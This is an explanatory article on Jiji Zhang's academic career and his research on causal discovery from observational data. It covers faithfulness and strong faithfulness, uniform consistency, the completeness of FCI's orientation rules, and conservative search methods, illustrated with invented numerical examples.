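# Jiji Zhang: career and work on causal inference

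## From logic in Beijing to causal inference at Carnegie Mellon, to 2006

Jiji Zhang is a philosopher who works on causal inference, the study of how to learn about cause and effect and use that knowledge. The most reliable way to learn about causes is usually an experiment, such as giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others to see whether it works. But many experiments would be unethical, too expensive or impossible, so researchers have only records of what happened when nobody interfered. Zhang studies how much they can reliably learn about causes from such records, and how far the answers can guide predictions and decisions. He has been a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong since 2023, after teaching at the California Institute of Technology, Lingnan University and Hong Kong Baptist University, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Professor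 Zhang Jiji*.

Zhang majored in logic and philosophy at Peking University, then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate. As he recalls in *ZHANG, Jiji*, a short autobiography on his department's website, he first hoped to become a mathematical logician. A course called "Probability and Artificial Intelligence" shifted his interest from deductive systems to inductive logic, which deals with evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Some years earlier, Glymour (1987) had announced an early offering of the course under the philosopher Kevin Kelly in *Philosophy Courses on Artificial Intelligence*. Its topics included medical expert systems, limits on what a computer can feasibly learn, and the automated construction of linear causal models, though the syllabus may well have changed by the time Zhang took it.

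According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ph.D. Alumni*, Zhang completed a master's thesis, "Consistency in Causal Inference Under a Variety of Assumptions", in December 2002 and a doctorate in August 2006, with the dissertation "Causal Inference and Reasoning in Causally Insufficient Systems". His advisers were Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who had written with a third author the book that made the department known for causal inference.

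### The Carnegie Mellon programme

Glymour helped found the philosophy department in 1985. He built a research group largely out of his own students, among them Spirtes, Kelly and Richard Scheines, as Dong (2025) recounts in *The Philosophy of Science in CMU and Pearl's Theory of Causality*. The group published its main work on causation in 1993.

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines disagreed with the statistics textbooks of the time. The textbooks warned that nobody could reliably infer causes from uncontrolled samples, although many of their readers bought them to do that. A common argument was that regression, the standard technique of fitting one variable to others, often gives wrong causal answers, and that no method can do what regression cannot. Spirtes and his colleagues accepted the complaint about regression but thought it was a reason to look for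 better methods.

Their own approach was to state axioms connecting causes with probabilities, prove theorems from them, and base search procedures on those theorems. A computer program, TETRAD II, could handle a hundred or more variables if the causal connections were sparse and the sample was large. The preface states openly that the procedures give correct information if every statistical decision along the way is correct. Spirtes and colleagues used simulations to study how often that happens in samples of ordinary size. Zhang's first published paper is about the gap between this conditional guarantee and how the procedures perform in such samples.

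### How a causal graph connects with data

Three variables are enough to show how the theory works. Let X be how much a person exercises, Y the person's appetite and Z body weight, and suppose for now that exercise affects weight only by way of appetite. The causal graph is then X → Y → Z. In a causal graph an arrow from one variable to another means that the one directly causes the other, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. To put invented numbers on it, rescale each variable to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and write:

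Y = 0.5X + error
Z = 0.6Y + error

The errors stand for everything else that affects appetite and weight, and they are independent of each other and of X. One extra standard deviation of exercise raises appetite by half a standard deviation.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. If a drug fixes everyone's appetite at the value y, written do(Y = y), the arrow from exercise to appetite disappears from the graph but the arrow from appetite to weight stays, so the drug affects weight but not exercise. Observing a large appetite, by contrast, is evidence that the person exercises a lot. Spirtes (2009) makes the same distinction in *A Tutorial On Causal Inference* with a barometer, whose reading predicts the atmospheric pressure until somebody turns the dial by hand.

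Economists had earlier represented interventions by removing equations from a model. Spirtes applied the idea to graphs and presented it at a congress in Uppsala in 1991. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causality later became the best known in AI, was there. Dong documents that Pearl has credited the talk with showing him that an intervention can be represented by deleting arrows from a graph. The Carnegie Mellon group also relied on Pearl's earlier method for reading independences off a graph.

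Conditional independence makes it possible to infer a graph from data. Two variables are conditionally independent if, given the values of certain others, they carry no information about each other. The causal Markov condition is the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. In the example, appetite is the only direct cause of weight, so among people with the same appetite, knowing how much someone exercises should not help us predict their weight. Exercise and weight have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but their partial correlation, which is what remains after allowing for appetite, is zero.

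Spirtes and colleagues proved that the condition holds for any system in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and of outside influences that are independent of one another. Philosophers still produced counterexamples. In one, based on a case of Wesley Salmon's, a cue ball strikes two balls at once. Even given that there was a collision, one ball dropping into its pocket makes it more likely that the other did too. The reply is that "there was a collision" describes the cause too coarsely, and that the two outcomes would be independent given the cue ball's exact momentum. Quantum mechanics poses a harder problem, because certain pairs of distant particles have correlated properties that no common cause seems able to explain, unless influences can travel instantaneously. Spirtes and colleagues granted this exception and compared the condition to classical mechanics, which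 astronomers still use for orbits although it is strictly false. They added that anyone who rejects the condition everywhere must also reject the reasoning behind experiments, where a correlation between treatment and outcome calls for a causal explanation.

Even with the condition in place, data rarely single out one graph. The chain X → Y → Z entails that exercise and weight are independent given appetite, but so do the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the graph X ← Y → Z, in which appetite causes both of the others. These three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they entail the same conditional independences, so independences alone cannot tell them apart. The graph X → Y ← Z is not equivalent to them. It makes exercise and weight independent, but dependent given appetite, because if a hearty eater does not exercise, the appetite must have another cause. No other graph over these three variables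 entails that pattern. As the department explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *Theory of Causation*, a correlation between two variables therefore cannot settle which causes which, but correlations among three or more sometimes can.

All this assumes that the list of variables leaves out no common cause. A hidden common cause is an unmeasured variable that causes two or more measured ones, such as an inherited trait that raises both appetite and weight. If there may be hidden common causes, the pattern just described no longer shows that exercise causes appetite, since one hidden variable could cause both exercise and appetite, and another could cause both appetite and weight. The pattern still shows that appetite causes neither exercise nor weight.

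Inferring a graph from data requires one more assumption, called faithfulness, that the data show no conditional independencies beyond those the causal graph entails. A graph with all three arrows, X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z, entails no independencies, so it is compatible with any data. If exercise and weight turn out to be independent given appetite, preferring the simple chain X → Y → Z means assuming that the independence comes from the causal structure and not from a numerical coincidence.

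### When effects cancel

Faithfulness can fail. Suppose that exercise also burns energy and so has a direct effect on weight of −0.3. The path through appetite contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the two effects cancel and exercise and weight are uncorrelated. Given appetite, though, they have a partial correlation of about −0.29. The structure X → Y ← Z produces this same pattern, in which X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y. A method that assumes faithfulness will therefore wrongly conclude that weight causes appetite and that exercise has no direct or indirect effect on weight. Allowing for hidden common causes leads to a more cautious conclusion, that appetite does not cause weight, but this is also false.

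Spirtes and colleagues discuss a case of this sort that the statistician E. H. Simpson made up in 1951. Of 52 patients, exactly half survive in both the treated and untreated groups. Yet the treated survive at a higher rate among the men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and among the women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). The only causal graph faithful to these figures has treatment and survival as causes of the patient's sex.

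The usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences have probability zero. For the effects in the example to cancel, the direct effect must be exactly −0.3, and any smooth probability distribution over the possible values gives a single value probability zero. This argument is sound for exact cancellation, but it helps much less when the sample is finite.

If the direct effect is −0.29 instead, faithfulness holds and the correlation between exercise and weight is 0.01. A test at the conventional 5% level needs roughly 38,000 cases to detect a correlation that small even half the time. With 1,000 cases, the test will miss the correlation in about 94 samples out of 100, but it will easily detect the partial correlation given appetite, which is about −0.28. So the method will usually draw the same wrong graph as before, even though every assumption is satisfied. If every direct effect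 between −0.5 and 0.5 were equally likely, the chance of exact cancellation would be zero, but the chance of a correlation within 0.05 of zero would be 10%.

### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes took up this problem in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), and Zhang's master's thesis supplied many of the details. The paper starts from two standards of reliability. Pₙ(error) denotes the probability that a method goes wrong on a sample of size n when the true distribution is P.

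- A method is pointwise consistent if, for every P, Pₙ(error) goes to zero as n grows.
- It is uniformly consistent if the largest value of Pₙ(error) over all the P that the assumptions allow goes to zero as n grows.

A pointwise consistent method converges to the right answer as the sample grows, but the sample size it needs depends on the unknown truth. With a uniformly consistent method, one can choose a sample size in advance that bounds the worst-case error. In a test of whether an effect has a certain value, the bound on wrongly accepting that value applies only when the true value differs from it by at least some fixed amount, because no finite sample can rule out every tiny difference.

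The exercise example shows how a method can meet the weaker standard but fail the stronger one. The test needs 38,000 cases for an even chance of success when the direct effect is −0.29, and about 3.8 million when it is −0.299. At any sample size, the test will fail for some value close enough to −0.3, and the error will be large because the method overlooks a direct effect of about 0.3 in size. James Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Larry Wasserman had already shown more generally that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, no informative method is uniformly consistent when the time order of the variables is unknown or there may be hidden common causes.

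Zhang and Spirtes responded by strengthening faithfulness. For linear models with normally distributed errors, they fix a small positive number λ. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if the partial correlation between every two variables, holding any set of other variables fixed, is greater than λ in absolute value unless the graph entails that it is zero. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness. In the example with −0.29, five of the six correlations and partial correlations are at least 0.28 in absolute value. The sixth is 0.01, so any λ of 0.01 or more excludes the case.

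From this assumption they prove that uniformly consistent discovery is possible. For any class of Markov equivalent graphs, there is a test that always gives a yes or no answer on whether the true graph belongs to the class, and its worst-case probabilities of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the class both go to zero. A class of graphs entails that certain partial correlations vanish and others do not, and finitely many variables have only finitely many partial correlations. The procedure tests each of them and accepts the class if every result is as the class requires. It can accept a wrong class or reject the right one only if at least one of these tests errs. Each test's worst-case error shrinks to zero because strong faithfulness rules out correlations between zero and λ. The existing search algorithms already rely on tests of this kind, so they need no modification. The argument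 also holds when there are hidden common causes.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.1, a 5% test needs about 1,300 cases to have a 95% chance of detecting any correlation the assumption permits. If λ is 0.01, it needs about 130,000.

Strong faithfulness also forbids weak arrows, which is a demanding assumption because many real causes have small effects. Zhang and Spirtes therefore offer an alternative, the k-Constraint, which adds to faithfulness the requirement that every partial correlation between two variables be at least k times the size of the direct effect between them. This allows weak arrows but rules out strong arrows between variables with a tiny partial correlation. They remark that social scientists who drop statistically insignificant variables and interpret the remaining coefficients causally already seem to assume something similar.

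Zhang and Spirtes show a drawback of the milder assumption with a four-variable example. Let X₁ and X₂ both cause X₃, and let X₃ cause X₄. Independences normally identify this graph uniquely, and with it the effect of X₃ on X₄. But if X₁ and X₂ affect X₃ only very weakly, the data look almost the same as data from a rival graph in which X₃ has no effect on X₄. They prove that under the k-Constraint no uniformly consistent test is guaranteed, even in the limit, to detect the true effect whenever the first graph is correct. A usable method has to return "no conclusion" when the correlations of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ fall below some threshold. The k-Constraint as they define it also generally fails to secure uniform consistency when hidden common causes are possible.

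For a given graph and any smooth prior probability over the strengths of its arrows, a small enough λ makes violations of strong faithfulness arbitrarily improbable. λ also has an upper limit, which depends on the number of variables if every possible graph is to be allowed. For example, three independent causes of a common effect cannot all have correlations with it above √3/3, or about 0.58. Zhang and Spirtes say that arguing for the assumption's plausibility is not their main purpose. They suggest, but do not prove, that something close to it is necessary for uniform consistency without substantial background knowledge. Later critics questioned how often strong faithfulness holds. A researcher who uses the result has to choose λ in advance, and the reliability of the error bound depends on that choice.

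The dissertation is about hidden common causes. The "causally insufficient" systems in its title are sets of measured variables that leave out a common cause of some of them. Zhang's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two conference papers from 2005 on when graphs with hidden variables are Markov equivalent, one with Spirtes and the other with Spirtes, Ayesha Ali and Thomas Richardson. The doctoral work led to the proof, published in 2008, that a set of rules for directing arrows in graphs of such systems is complete.

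## Caltech and the early Lingnan years: hidden causes and cautious search, 2006 to 2013

Zhang went from Carnegie Mellon to the California Institute of Technology, where he worked in the Division of the Humanities and Social Sciences. His papers list Caltech as his address from 2006 until at least July 2008. He had moved to Lingnan University in Hong Kong by 2012. That year he published *A comparison of three Occam's razors for Markovian causal models*, which acknowledges a Hong Kong research grant whose number begins with Lingnan's initials. Most of his work in these years continued two themes of his student work, hidden common causes and the risk that faithfulness fails.

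### Searching for causes when some are hidden

Zhang's dissertation had dealt at length with FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm from the Carnegie Mellon group. FCI looks for causal relations among the measured variables without assuming that they include every common cause. Its output is a partial ancestral graph, which shows what all Markov equivalent causal structures share when there may be hidden common causes. Two variables have an edge between them if no set of other measured variables makes them independent. The marks at the ends of the edge carry the causal information:

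- A → B: A causes B, directly or through other variables.
- A ↔ B: neither causes the other, and a hidden variable causes both.
- A o→ B: B does not cause A, but the independences do not settle whether A causes B.
- A o–o B: the independences settle neither end.

FCI starts with an edge between every two variables, with a circle at each end of the edge. For each pair, it searches for a set of other variables given which the two are independent. If it finds one, it deletes the edge and records the set. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, describes a further round of tests, which FCI needs because hidden common causes can make the right set harder to find.

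FCI then works out the directions of the edges. Suppose B has edges to both A and C, but A and C have no edge between them. If the recorded set for A and C leaves out B, FCI puts arrowheads at B on both edges, meaning that B causes neither A nor C. If B did cause one of them, A and C would be associated through B, and only a set containing B could make them independent. FCI then applies further rules to fill in more marks until no rule applies.

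### A case with four variables

Let W₁ be how much someone exercises, W₂ whether they carry a certain gene variant, X their appetite and Y their weight. Suppose that in the data W₁ and W₂ are independent of each other, both are associated with X, X is associated with Y, and both W₁ and W₂ are independent of Y given X.

FCI deletes the edges W₁–W₂, W₁–Y and W₂–Y, which leaves X joined to each of the other three. The recorded set for W₁ and W₂ does not contain X (it is empty), so FCI puts arrowheads at X on the edges from W₁ and W₂. The recorded set for W₁ and Y does contain X, so the edges joining X to W₁ and Y cannot both have arrowheads at X. The edge from W₁ already has one, so the edge to Y must be X → Y.

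The same conclusion follows from ruling out the alternatives. If weight caused appetite, exercise and weight would be independent overall but dependent given appetite, which is the opposite of what the data show. A hidden common cause of appetite and weight would also make exercise and weight dependent given appetite. Suppose a hidden trait raises appetite by 0.5 standard deviations and weight by 0.6, exercise raises appetite by 0.5, and appetite has no effect on weight. Among people with the same appetite, those who exercise more would tend to have less of the trait and so weigh less. The partial correlation between exercise and weight given appetite would be about −0.18, but in the data it is zero. So appetite causes weight, and no hidden variable causes both.

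The argument depends on both W₁ and W₂. With exercise alone, the data would be equally consistent with weight causing appetite and appetite causing exercise. The conclusion about exercise is also weaker than the one about appetite. The edge W₁ o→ X means that exercise may cause appetite, or a hidden variable may cause both.

In *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2006) built a search method around this pattern. In FCI, one mistaken independence test can delete an edge or point an arrow the wrong way, even if the resulting graph fits the rest of the data badly. Their method instead scores all 543 causal graphs over four variables by overall fit. They proved that, with enough data and under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, the graph above scores highest only if X causes Y with no unmeasured common cause.

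Zhang later returned to the case in *On the unity between observational and experimental causal discovery* (2022), drawing on a comparison by Richard Scheines. In a randomised trial, a coin toss influences who takes the drug and affects recovery only through the drug. W₁ plays a similar role here, although it may share a hidden cause with X rather than influence it, and the researcher has to discover from the data that W₁ is suitable.

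### Completing the rules

FCI's original rules were sound, meaning that every mark they add is correct if the assumptions hold and the tests make no mistakes. It was an open problem whether they found every mark the independences determine. A 2005 paper by Ali, Richardson, Spirtes and Zhang implied that they find all the arrowheads among these. In *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2007), Zhang showed that they miss some tails, the plain ends of arrows, and added six rules that find the rest. The proof was too long for the conference paper and filled much of a dissertation chapter. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the result as *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (2008).

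An invented example shows what the original rules miss. Stress and blood pressure each have edges to sleep and diet. Sleep and diet are independent given stress, and stress and blood pressure are independent given both sleep and diet. The original rules establish that blood pressure does not cause sleep, but not whether sleep causes blood pressure.

One of Zhang's rules implies that sleep causes blood pressure. Suppose it did not. The edge between them would then come from a hidden common cause and have an arrowhead at sleep. But sleep belongs to the set that makes stress and blood pressure independent, so its edges with those two variables cannot both have arrowheads at sleep, and sleep must cause stress. By the same reasoning, stress must cause diet, and diet must cause blood pressure. Sleep would then cause blood pressure through stress and diet, which contradicts the assumption.

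Three of the six new rules, including this one, can turn A o→ B into A → B. The other three matter only if there may be selection bias, which arises when the variables under study affect who ends up in the sample. Zhang illustrates it with a randomised trial of a useless drug whose unpleasant side effects are worse for sicker patients. Those who suffer most drop out, so the treated patients who remain are healthier than the controls and the drug appears to help. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson had shown in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (1995) that FCI still works in such cases if one reads its output more cautiously.

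With the new rules FCI is complete, which means that the independences do not determine any of the marks it leaves as circles. To prove this, Zhang had to show that for each circle, one equivalent structure has an arrowhead in that place and another has a tail. The 2005 result already guaranteed the tails. The hardest part was finding the arrowheads for edges of the form A o→ B. He constructed an equivalent structure containing A → B, then changed arrows into double-headed ones, one at a time and without altering the independences, until the edge became A ↔ B.

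FCI can be complete and still learn little, since in some cases every mark in the correct output is a circle. Its completeness covers only what can be inferred from conditional independences, and methods that make further assumptions, such as linear relationships and errors that are not normally distributed, can sometimes learn more. The theorem also assumes that the independence tests are right. In *Error probabilities for inference of causal directions* (2008), Zhang showed that under ordinary faithfulness no sample size bounds the worst-case error, even for a researcher who already knows which variables are connected and needs only to find the directions.

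The rules remain in use. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) reproduces them in Zhang's formulation.

### From a partial graph to a prediction

Knowing that one thing causes another is not enough to predict what an intervention will do. In the sleep example, sleep affects blood pressure, but a hidden variable may affect both. The association between sleep and blood pressure would then mix the effect of sleep with that of the hidden variable.

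In *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, Zhang (2008) distinguishes arrows that rule out a hidden common cause from those that do not. In the simplest case, he calls an arrow A → B visible if some third variable has an edge with an arrowhead at A and no edge to B. A longer chain of variables can sometimes make the arrow visible too. If an arrow is visible, no hidden variable causes both A and B. Otherwise, at least one causal structure that fits the graph contains such a variable.

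In the four-variable case, exercise has an edge with an arrowhead at appetite and no edge to weight, so the arrow from appetite to weight is visible. It follows that

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | X = x).

If a drug gave everyone appetite x, their weights would have the distribution already seen among people with that appetite. The arrow from sleep to blood pressure fails the test because, although stress has an edge to sleep and none to blood pressure, that edge has a circle at sleep instead of an arrowhead.

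Visibility is part of Zhang's adaptation of Pearl's do-calculus to partial ancestral graphs. Pearl's calculus consists of three rules for converting probabilities under intervention into probabilities that a researcher can estimate from observations. It requires a known causal graph, which data alone seldom identify. Zhang's rules use a partial ancestral graph instead, and whenever one of them applies, Pearl's corresponding rule applies to every causal graph the partial graph allows. "Generalized Do-Calculus with Testable Causal Assumptions", which dblp lists under 2007, is an earlier paper on the subject. The assumptions are testable because different partial ancestral graphs entail different independences.

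Zhang illustrated the calculus with an example borrowed from *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which concerns smoking, lung cancer, genotype, income and parents' smoking habits. Genotype has edges to both smoking and cancer, and the arrow from smoking to cancer is visible. His calculus gives

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(cancer | smoking, genotype) × P(genotype),

where the sum runs over the genotypes. To put invented numbers on it, suppose half the population carries a risky variant, but 80% of smokers do. Among smokers, 20% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers get cancer. The observed rate among smokers is 18%, but if everyone smoked it would be 15%. The graph also has an arrow from genotype to cancer, but that arrow is not visible, so the calculus does not justify the corresponding prediction about altering genotypes.

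The calculus can miss predictions that the partial graph supports. Zhang gave a four-variable example in which setting X makes no difference to the probability of W given Y and Z in any of the compatible causal graphs, yet his rules cannot derive this. In the same paper, he partly addressed the problem by finding conditions under which a probability stays the same after an intervention. If the conditions fail, at least one compatible causal graph does not guarantee that it stays the same. Complete methods for computing effects from partial ancestral graphs came later, in his work with Elias Bareinboim.

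### Marking a case as ambiguous

All these results rely on faithfulness. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes (2006) split this assumption into two parts that search algorithms use at different stages.

- Adjacency-faithfulness: if one variable directly causes another, the two are dependent whatever other variables are held fixed.
- Orientation-faithfulness: suppose A and C are each directly connected to B but not to each other. If both cause B, they are dependent given any set that includes B. If not, they are dependent given any set that leaves B out.

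A researcher who assumes adjacency-faithfulness can test orientation-faithfulness. Suppose the colour of wrapping paper that a shop has in stock (A) affects whether a parcel is unwrapped, red or blue (B). Wrapping adds to the parcel's price (C), but the colour makes no difference. Then A and C are independent, both on their own and given B. Adjacency-faithfulness holds, but orientation-faithfulness fails because it requires A and C to be dependent without conditioning on B.

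The standard PC algorithm, a relative of FCI that assumes there are no hidden common causes, gets this wrong. It tests the smallest sets first, finds that A and C are independent without B, and outputs A → B ← C, which means that the price affects the wrapping. The authors' conservative PC checks further sets, drawn from the variables still connected to A or to C. If B is in none of the sets that make A and C independent, it draws the two arrows into B. If B is in all of them, it rules that pattern out. If B is in some but not others, as here, it marks the triple as ambiguous.

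Ramsey and colleagues proved that conservative PC gives correct results under the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness, provided the independence tests are right. If full faithfulness holds, it gives the same answer as PC. Conservative PC makes the same mistake as PC in the earlier example, where exercise directly affects weight but the two are uncorrelated because the effects cancel. This violates adjacency-faithfulness.

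They also expected it to help when faithfulness barely holds. To test this, they simulated linear systems of 5 to 100 variables, with five random causal graphs at each size and 1,000 cases per graph. Sparse graphs had at most as many arrows as variables, and denser ones had up to twice as many. To create near-violations, they set 5% of the effects between −0.001 and 0.001. The rest were between 0.5 and 1.5 in absolute value.

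Conservative PC drew significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC and missed about as many true ones, so PC's extra arrowheads were mostly wrong. It ran only slightly slower. It marked about 30% of the eligible triples as ambiguous in the sparse graphs and about 40% in the denser ones. These results are good evidence for the method in systems of that kind, but they come from only five graphs at each size. The authors did not consider them conclusive and wanted to see a comparison on real data.

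They were already working on a version for hidden common causes. *Bayesian network structure learning with causal effects* (2020) lists a conservative FCI alongside the version with Zhang's added rules. However, changing how FCI identifies directions can make it incomplete. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) gives an example in which FCI with a related safeguard, the majority rule, misses arrowheads that the standard version finds.

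### Why prefer the simpler graph?

Because a graph with every possible arrow fits any data, discovery needs some preference for simpler graphs. The weakest one discussed here is the minimality condition of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. Under this condition, deleting any arrows from the true causal graph produces a graph that violates the causal Markov condition, so every arrow is needed to account for the probabilities.

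In *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, Zhang and Spirtes (2011) argued that this is more than a preference for simplicity. According to Lingnan's records, they had presented the work at a philosophy of science meeting in Pittsburgh in November 2008. They start from interventionism, the view that causes are what one could use to change their effects. In James Woodward's version, which the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt quotes, X is a direct cause of Z if some possible intervention on X would change Z or its probabilities while further interventions hold all other variables fixed.

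Suppose one could delete the arrow from X to Z without violating the Markov condition. Then Z would be independent of X given Z's other direct causes. If every combination of values has a positive probability, the probabilities for Z would be the same at every value of X with those other causes fixed. No intervention on X could then change Z while the other variables stayed fixed, so X would not be a direct cause of Z, and the arrow should not have been there. An interventionist who accepts the Markov condition must therefore also accept minimality.

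The argument breaks down when some combinations never occur, as happens when one variable determines another. For example, a switch might always turn on a fan and also power a heater, with the switch, the fan and the room temperature as the recorded variables. The switch directly affects the temperature, since stopping the fan by hand would leave the heater running. But in the data the fan is on exactly when the switch is on, so once we know whether the fan is on, knowing the switch's position adds no information about the temperature. A graph without the arrow from switch to temperature therefore fits the data perfectly, and minimality fails. Zhang and Spirtes argued that interventionists still have a practical reason to assume minimality in such cases. In their view, a method of causal inference should be judged partly by how people will use the graph to reason about what would happen if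 things were different.

In his comparison of three Occam's razors, Zhang set this condition beside two stronger ones. Pearl's minimality condition says that no other graph satisfying the Markov condition entails all the independences of the true graph and more besides. Faithfulness is stronger still. The examples above separate the three:

| Example | Minimality (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines) | Minimality (Pearl) | Faithfulness |
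|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping paper and price | holds | holds | fails |
| Exercise with cancelling effects | holds | fails | fails |
| Switch, fan and heater | fails | fails | fails |

Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, later extended this kind of comparison to many more assumptions.

Zhang identified a condition under which Pearl's minimality assumption is as safe as the weaker form of minimality. He also found that Pearl's assumption is, in an important sense, as strong as faithfulness. If a causal graph is faithful to the data, only that graph and its Markov equivalents satisfy Pearl's assumption, so the two assumptions select the same graphs. In the exercise example, a researcher who replaced faithfulness with Pearl's assumption would still conclude that weight causes appetite.

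## Lingnan, 2013 to 2021: weaker assumptions and work with Kun Zhang and Elias Bareinboim

By 2014 Zhang was an associate professor of philosophy at Lingnan, and Hong Kong's Research Grants Council was funding much of his work. One grant supported *Logical Investigations of Causal Models and Counterfactual Structures*, a Lingnan project with Frederick Eberhardt and Yimu Yin. The project won him a university prize in April 2019. In most of his papers from these years, he tried to make causal inference work under weaker assumptions and with messier data.

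### How often strong faithfulness fails

The error bound that Zhang and Spirtes proved in 2003 depends on strong faithfulness, which rules out correlations and partial correlations below a threshold λ unless the causal graph makes them zero. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues found that randomly generated systems usually violate this assumption.

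They simulated linear systems with effects drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, using 10,000 random graphs for each setting. With ten variables, each directly connected to two others on average, strong faithfulness failed in nearly all systems when λ was 0.1, in about 90% when it was 0.01 and in about 70% when it was 0.001. The lower failure rate at 0.001 has little practical use, because a test at the 5% level needs about 13 million cases to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

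Weak effects cause some of these failures. Consider a tree, in which arrows branch out from one variable and only one path joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel. A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, and each has a probability λ of being weaker than λ. Strong faithfulness therefore fails with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1).

With 100 variables and λ = 0.01, that is 63%.

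The remaining failures occur when effects cancel each other out. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, the same kind of calculation gives a failure rate of at least 9% for a tree and at least 37% if the connections form a single loop. If one variable affects another through eight parallel intermediate variables, the rate is above 99.9%. Making all the effects large lowers the rate considerably in trees but hardly at all in dense graphs, where large effects can also cancel.

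These percentages depend on how the simulation draws the effects. Uhler and colleagues note that near-violations would be more common if most effects were close to zero, and less common if most were close to 1 or −1. Still, their results make it hard to treat strong faithfulness as a harmless technical assumption, especially with many variables.

### Allowing weak effects

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, proposed a replacement that allows weak effects. It restricts only triangles, which are sets of three variables with an arrow between every two of them. For a small positive number k and any triangle X, Y, Z, it requires the following:

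- If X and Z both directly cause Y, their partial correlation given any set that includes Y is at least k times the size of the direct effect between them.
- Otherwise, the same holds for any set that leaves Y out.

Exercise, appetite and weight form a triangle when exercise affects weight both directly and through appetite. In the earlier example, a direct effect of −0.29 nearly cancels an indirect effect of 0.3, leaving a correlation of 0.01. The correlation is about 3% of the size of the direct effect, so the assumption rules this case out if k is 0.1. If the direct effect is just 0.01, the correlation is 0.31 and the assumption holds.

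Spirtes and Zhang also changed the standard of success. Their procedure estimates the sizes of direct effects, and it is allowed to answer "Unknown" or to miss an arrow if the effect is small. They proved that, for any chosen margin of error, the largest probability of an estimate being wrong by more than that margin goes to zero as the sample grows.

Effects can still cancel outside triangles, and the procedure has to detect when they do. Suppose exercise raises appetite by 0.5, appetite raises calories eaten by 0.8, calories raise weight by 0.75, and exercise directly lowers weight by 0.3. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3, which cancels the direct effect and leaves exercise and weight uncorrelated. The standard PC algorithm then deletes the edge between them and returns a chain running from exercise through appetite and calories to weight.

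The new procedure treats the missing edge as provisional and checks the chain against the causal Markov condition. If the chain were right, exercise and weight would be independent given appetite, but their partial correlation is about −0.29. The chain fails the check, so the procedure returns "Unknown" for every effect.

This caution has drawbacks. With ten variables, each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, and tests that hold many variables fixed are worse at detecting real dependence. The proof also assumes linear relationships, normally distributed errors and no hidden common causes. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) removes the restriction to linear, normal systems but leaves the problem of hidden common causes unsolved. Spirtes and Zhang did not know whether their assumption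 is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness when there are many variables.

In "The Three Faces of Faithfulness" (2016), Zhang and Spirtes distinguished three roles of the faithfulness assumption. It reduces the number of causal graphs compatible with the same probabilities. It makes faster algorithms reliable, since PC can stop testing a pair of variables as soon as it finds one set that makes them independent. It also lets algorithms become reliable with smaller samples. A weaker assumption may serve one of these roles well and another badly. For example, when faithfulness holds and the tests make no mistakes, the cautious procedure of 2014 finds as much structure as the standard one but needs many more tests.

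### Learning without faithfulness

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, dropped faithfulness and all similar assumptions, keeping only the causal Markov condition and the assumption that the cases in a sample are independent draws from the same distribution. No method can then always find the truth. If the effects of exercise on weight cancel exactly, the data look just as they would if exercise and weight both caused appetite. Any method must give the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in one.

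Lin, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, and Zhang asked which case a method should give up. They looked for the best standard that a method could still meet, and required at least two things:

- For each class of Markov equivalent graphs, the method eventually settles on the truth, except in a negligible set of cases. A set is negligible here if every region of possibilities, however small, contains a smaller region free of it.
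- Wherever the method succeeds, its success is stable. Its worst-case error also goes to zero across all systems in the same class whose probabilities are close enough to the true ones.

They proved that at least one method meets both requirements, at least for variables with finitely many values. They also proved that every such method fails whenever the true graph violates Pearl's minimality condition, which happens when the effects of exercise cancel out.

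The exercise example shows why. If a method gets the cancelling case right, the second requirement means it must also get right every system with all three arrows and nearly the same probabilities. The first requirement means it must correctly choose the rival graph, in which exercise and weight both cause appetite, for some probabilities very close to the original ones. But a graph with all three arrows can produce those probabilities too. The method would then choose the rival when all three arrows are present, which contradicts the second requirement.

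This is a reason to proceed as if minimality were true, whether or not it is. Lin and Zhang extended the argument to faithfulness for data that are faithful to some graph, a condition researchers can test. However, the result does not resolve the problem raised by Uhler and colleagues, because many distributions can lie close to a negligible set, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy still depends on the unknown truth.

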